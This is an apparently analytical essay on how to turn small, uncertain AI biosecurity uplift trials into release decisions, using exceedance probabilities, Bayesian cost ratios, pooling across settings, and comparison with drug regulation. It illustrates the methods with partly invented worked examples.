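Anthropic compared the estimated uplift ratio from its virology trials with a threshold of 2. If the true ratio is exactly 2, the estimate has about an even chance of falling on either side, however many people take part. With a flat prior, an estimate above 2 means there is a more than 50% probability that the true ratio exceeds 2.

The ratios for Claude Opus 4.5 (1.97) and Opus 4 (1.82) had no published intervals, but with nine people per group and a standard deviation of half the mean, the standard error would be 0.24 on the log scale. The probability that the true ratio exceeded the danger threshold of 2 would then be 47% for Opus 4.5, too high for most people to call a pass, and 34% for Opus 4.

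#### The 90th-percentile floor

Anterola and colleagues propose one minimum threshold for all companies. Experts would estimate, with intervals, how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine these estimates in thousands of simulated scenarios. The threshold would be crossed if the overall success ratio at the 90th percentile of the scenarios exceeded a registered value, such as 2. A 10% probability that the ratio exceeds 2 would then be enough.

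The uplift would also have to come from the stages where physical obstacles or a lack of hands-on skill now stop people, because better information alone may not change the outcome. Anterola and colleagues call their proposal a target specification because nobody has yet produced the estimates for those stages. They also want the uplift at those stages to be statistically significant, which could undo the caution of using the 90th percentile. Weak evidence of a large effect can raise the 90th percentile without being statistically significant.

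#### Weighing the two errors

The Bayesian rule starts from the costs of being wrong. Let p be the exceedance probability, F the cost of a false alarm (unnecessary safeguards) and M the cost of a miss (a dangerous model without them). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not acting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on a catastrophe. The other rules can be translated into the same terms and applied to the four invented trials pooled by hand earlier, with τ = 0.5:

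| Rule | Probability needed to act | Implied cost of a miss | Decision for the four trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect significantly above 1 | No cut-off for exceeding 2 | – | Don't act (interval 0.8 to 3.6) |
| Estimate above 2 | 50% | 1 false alarm | Don't act (estimate 1.7) |
| 90th percentile above 2 | 10% | 9 false alarms | Act (90th percentile 3.8) |
| Bayesian, with a miss costing three false alarms | 25% | 3 false alarms | Act (probability 40%) |

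The Bayesian rule in this form treats every missed crossing as equally harmful, whether the true odds ratio is 2.1 or 20. If τ rises from 0.5 to 1, the probability that a new setting's odds ratio exceeds 2 rises only from 40% to 47%, but the probability that it exceeds 5 rises from 4% to 19%. When harm grows with the size of the effect, the analyst should average the harm over the whole posterior distribution.

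### The four trials against a threshold of 2

The exceedance probability is the area under the posterior curve above the threshold, which is ln 2 = 0.69 on the log odds scale. For a normal posterior with estimate m and standard deviation s, the threshold lies (0.69 − m)/s standard deviations above the estimate, or below it if the value is negative. In the first trial, the estimate is 1.2 with a standard error of 0.8, so the threshold is 0.63 standard deviations below the estimate and the probability is 74%.

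Analysed separately with flat priors, the other trials give 7%, 63% and 28%. Three of the four results are above the 25% cut-off for acting, but the most precise one is below it. A developer could therefore defend acting or not acting by choosing which trial to cite.

Pooling replaces the four answers with one for each value of τ:

| τ | Average odds ratio exceeds 2 | New-setting odds ratio exceeds 2 |
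|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 40% |
| 1 | 43% | 47% |

The two analysts who disagreed about τ get probabilities of 24% and 38% for a new setting. The first is just below the cut-off and the second is well above it, so whether the probability exceeds the cut-off depends on their priors. With half-normal priors for τ, the probability is 24% for a scale of 0.2, 30% for the default scale of 0.5, and 34% for a scale of 1.

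The two analysts' probabilities favor different decisions, but by very different margins. Acting has a higher expected loss than not acting by only 0.03 false alarms under the first analyst's probabilities, while not acting is worse by 0.50 false alarms under the second's. Someone who gives the two analysts equal weight gets a probability of 31%, which is high enough that they should act.

The exceedance probability reaches 25% when τ is about 0.18, so a developer who doesn't want to act has to argue that true effects vary less than that. Four small trials aren't enough to determine τ, but the median in medicine is 0.28, and effects probably vary more across uplift trials than across drug trials.

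### The Active Site estimate

Hong and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for an unseen laboratory task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did not report the probability that the ratio exceeds 2, but an analyst can approximate it by assuming that the log of the ratio is normally distributed. The logs of the interval's limits have a midpoint of 0.33 and imply a standard deviation of 0.32. The log of 2 is 0.69, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the midpoint, so the probability is about 13%. The same approximation gives an 85% probability of any benefit, close to the published 85.5%.

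Acting is the cheaper choice when the cost of a miss, measured in false alarms, exceeds (1 − p)/p:

| Threshold risk ratio | Probability of exceeding it | Act if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 1.4 false alarms |
| 2 | 13% | 6.7 false alarms |
| 3 | 0.9% | About 110 false alarms |

With a threshold of 2, a developer would act if they thought a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not if they thought it was three times as bad. The ratio could well be higher than ten, because a miss might contribute to an attack, while a false alarm means engineering work and some wrongly blocked questions. For the core sequence of tasks, where the estimate was 1.32, the probability of crossing the threshold is 7%, and the developer should act if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

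These probabilities describe the chatbots of mid-2025, not any current model.

### Which effect should govern the decision

The average effect is useful for questions about AI in general, such as whether a government should fund more research on uplift. It is the wrong quantity for a release decision because it leaves out the variation between settings. In the four-trial example at τ = 0.5, if there were a hundred similar trials with the same average, the probability that the average odds ratio exceeds 2 would fall to about 2%, but the probability that the odds ratio in a new setting exceeds 2 would still be about 38%.

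A decision about one model should use that model's new-setting effect with the tools its users will have. In the grid of three model families and three tool conditions, family A has a 26% chance of exceeding an odds ratio of 2 in a chat window, 64% with search and 71% with an agent. If customers can connect the model to their own agent software, the chat estimate is too low, regardless of which tools the developer's own product includes.

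Attackers can choose their tools, which is an argument for using the tested combination with the highest uplift. But the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Using the combination with the highest exceedance probability after pooling partly corrects for this. Pooling can hide a single dangerous family, so the developer should also check the probability from that family's own trials.

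An untested combination may be worse than any tested one. The 71% for family A with an agent is a prediction from other combinations, and the developer should still include it, even though no trial has confirmed it.

### How far the evidence must shift

Bias, a coding error or chance may have distorted any of the trials. An analyst can calculate how large each distortion would have to be to change the decision, instead of guessing how large it is. If the distortion needed is implausibly large, doubts about that trial don't matter to the decision. Phillippo and colleagues (2019) recommend this approach for medical guidelines in *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE*.

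In the four-trial example, with τ = 0.5 and a 25% cut-off, the developer should act. The decision reverses if the pooled log odds ratio falls from 0.54 to 0.27. Each trial contributes to the average in proportion to its weight, so dividing the required fall of 0.26 by a trial's share of the weight gives the change needed in that trial alone:

| Trial | Observed odds ratio | Odds ratio at which the decision reverses |
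|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.58 |

Each of these changes is about two standard errors. In each case the trial would have to show AI making people less successful, so an error in one trial is unlikely to matter.

A bias that all four trials share is a much greater concern. If every odds ratio is too high by a factor of 1.3, the decision reverses. Control participants who make less effort and graders who favour AI-written text could together produce most of that bias, judging by the invented ranges used earlier to illustrate bias adjustment. The developer would learn more from checking for shared flaws than from re-examining the trial with the oddest result.

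The decision not to act at τ = 0 is even more fragile. It reverses if the odds ratios are only 7% too low, and AI use by the control groups could easily lower them by that much.

The same calculation applies to the Active Site estimate. With a 25% cut-off, 13% means no action, but the decision reverses if newer models raise the risk ratio by 16%. The better advice of 2026 models could easily raise it that much, so the 2025 estimate can't justify leaving safeguards off a 2026 model.

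### What one more trial is worth

A new trial has value for this decision only if its result could change what the developer does. Suppose the developer is assessing a new model exchangeable with those in the four trials, and τ is 0.5. The model's log odds ratio has a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.62, and the exceedance probability is 40%. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the developer applies safeguards, with an expected loss of 0.60 false alarms.

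If somebody could reveal the true effect, the developer would never make either error, so perfect information is worth 0.60 false alarms. No real study can be worth more than that. To value a real one, the analyst works through what might happen:

1. Draw a true effect for the new model from the current distribution.
2. Simulate the trial's result for that effect.
3. Update the exceedance probability and apply the 25% cut-off.
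4. Record the cost of any error.
5. Repeat many times, and compare the average cost with 0.60.

If the trial tests the new model directly with a standard error of 0.4, the average cost falls to 0.29, a saving of 0.31 times the cost of a false alarm. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so a trial at that price would pay for itself if a false alarm, which leads to unnecessary safeguards, cost the developer more than about $6 million.

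A trial of the same size on a different model would be worth less than 0.02 false alarms, because it would improve the estimate of the average, which is not the main source of uncertainty about the new model. If τ is uncertain, such a trial would be worth somewhat more because it would also provide information about τ. Pooling can therefore reduce the amount of new data a developer needs, but it is a poor reason to skip testing the new model.

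Under the starting assumptions, the developer already applies safeguards, so the trial is valuable only because it might show they are unnecessary. Its value is usually highest when the exceedance probability is close to the cut-off. At 2% or 90%, a small trial would rarely change the decision, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

Delay also reduces a trial's value. If the result takes a year and the developer will replace the model within six months, the trial helps only with decisions about later models.

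### The precedent from drug regulation

Drug regulators have long used pre-set rules to turn uncertain trial results into decisions. In its draft guidance on Bayesian trials, the FDA still asks for the success criterion in advance. An AI developer could likewise register the threshold, the cut-off and the effect that governs the decision before a trial begins. Registering one trial at a time would partly answer Anthropic's objection that AI changes too quickly to specify evaluations in a long-term policy.

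The burden of proof is different, however, because a company that wants to sell a drug has to show that it works. With a flat prior, a conventional one-sided test at the 2.5% level corresponds to a 97.5% probability of benefit. By the cost formula, that standard treats approving a useless drug as 39 times as bad as rejecting a useful one. An equally strict rule for AI would require a developer to show that the probability of the odds ratio exceeding 2 is below 2.5% before releasing a model without extra safeguards, and the four trials fall far short of showing that.

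More trials of the same kind would not be enough to meet this standard. If τ is 0.5, the effect in a new setting has a standard deviation of at least 0.5, however many trials are run. To pass, the average odds ratio would have to be below 0.75, which means AI would have to make people clearly worse at the task. If a common protocol reduced τ to 0.2, an average odds ratio of up to 1.35 would pass. A regulator who wanted drug-style proof would therefore have to standardise the trials first.

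Unlike drug companies, AI developers largely judge their own safety arguments. A false alarm mostly harms the developer, while a miss mostly harms the public, so a developer has a reason to set the cost ratio too low. Anthropic writes that third parties overseeing all leading developers would probably be the best judges of whether a safety argument is adequate. Such a body could also set the cost ratio and the priors.

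### The case against relying on pooled estimates

The most serious objection is that pooling can't correct for trials that measure the wrong outcome. Trials measure written plans, quiz answers or harmless laboratory work, and nobody can ethically measure a real attack. Pooling ten such trials may give a precise estimate of how much AI helps with those tasks, but not of how much it would help with an attack.

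An estimate for a single stage can overstate or understate AI's effect on the whole project. Suppose AI raises the chance of a workable plan from 60% to 90%, an odds ratio of 6. If every other stage is unaffected, the chance of completing the project rises by a factor of only 1.5. But if AI raises the chance of success at each of five stages by a factor of 1.3, the overall chance rises by a factor of 3.7, although the chance at no single stage comes close to doubling.

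This is a good reason to apply the threshold to the whole project and to prioritize hands-on trials, but a weaker reason to do without an estimate. Without one, a developer still has to decide whether the threshold is crossed and still makes assumptions about the missing stages, but those assumptions are harder to see.

An analyst can also include the doubt in the probability, so that reassuring results from a doubtful outcome reassure us less. Suppose there is an even chance that the Active Site tasks give no information about the real threat, and that the analyst would then put the probability of a doubling at 30%. The overall probability is halfway between 13% and 30%, or about 22%. The developer should now act if a miss is more than 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 6.7 times.

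Another objection is that trial results may arrive after a model is released. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 between those dates.

A developer can put the safeguards in place first and use the trial to decide whether to relax them. Anthropic took the first step with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without what it called "definitive evidence", according to Anterola and colleagues. A developer can also use a pooled model of earlier trials to make a prediction before release. Natural points to use it include the safety reviews that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes between research, staff use and public release.

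The decision at the lower threshold is largely settled for the strongest models. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Pooled novice trials are now more useful for assessing smaller models, models with downloadable weights, and any proposal to loosen safeguards.

Anthropic judged with "some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the upper threshold, and novice trials can't resolve that uncertainty because the threshold concerns expert teams. The evidence on experts comes from small exercises. For Mythos 5.2, thezvi quotes Anthropic's report that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These self-reports are much weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group would be.

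With eight of the 16 working without AI, the standard error of the log odds ratio would be at least 1.0, and the interval would run from about a seventh of the estimated odds ratio to seven times it. Repeating that trial for six successive models, with τ = 0.3, would reduce the standard error of the average effect to about 0.43. Because the average would cover several generations of models, the analyst would need a term for improvement over time before applying the result to the newest one.
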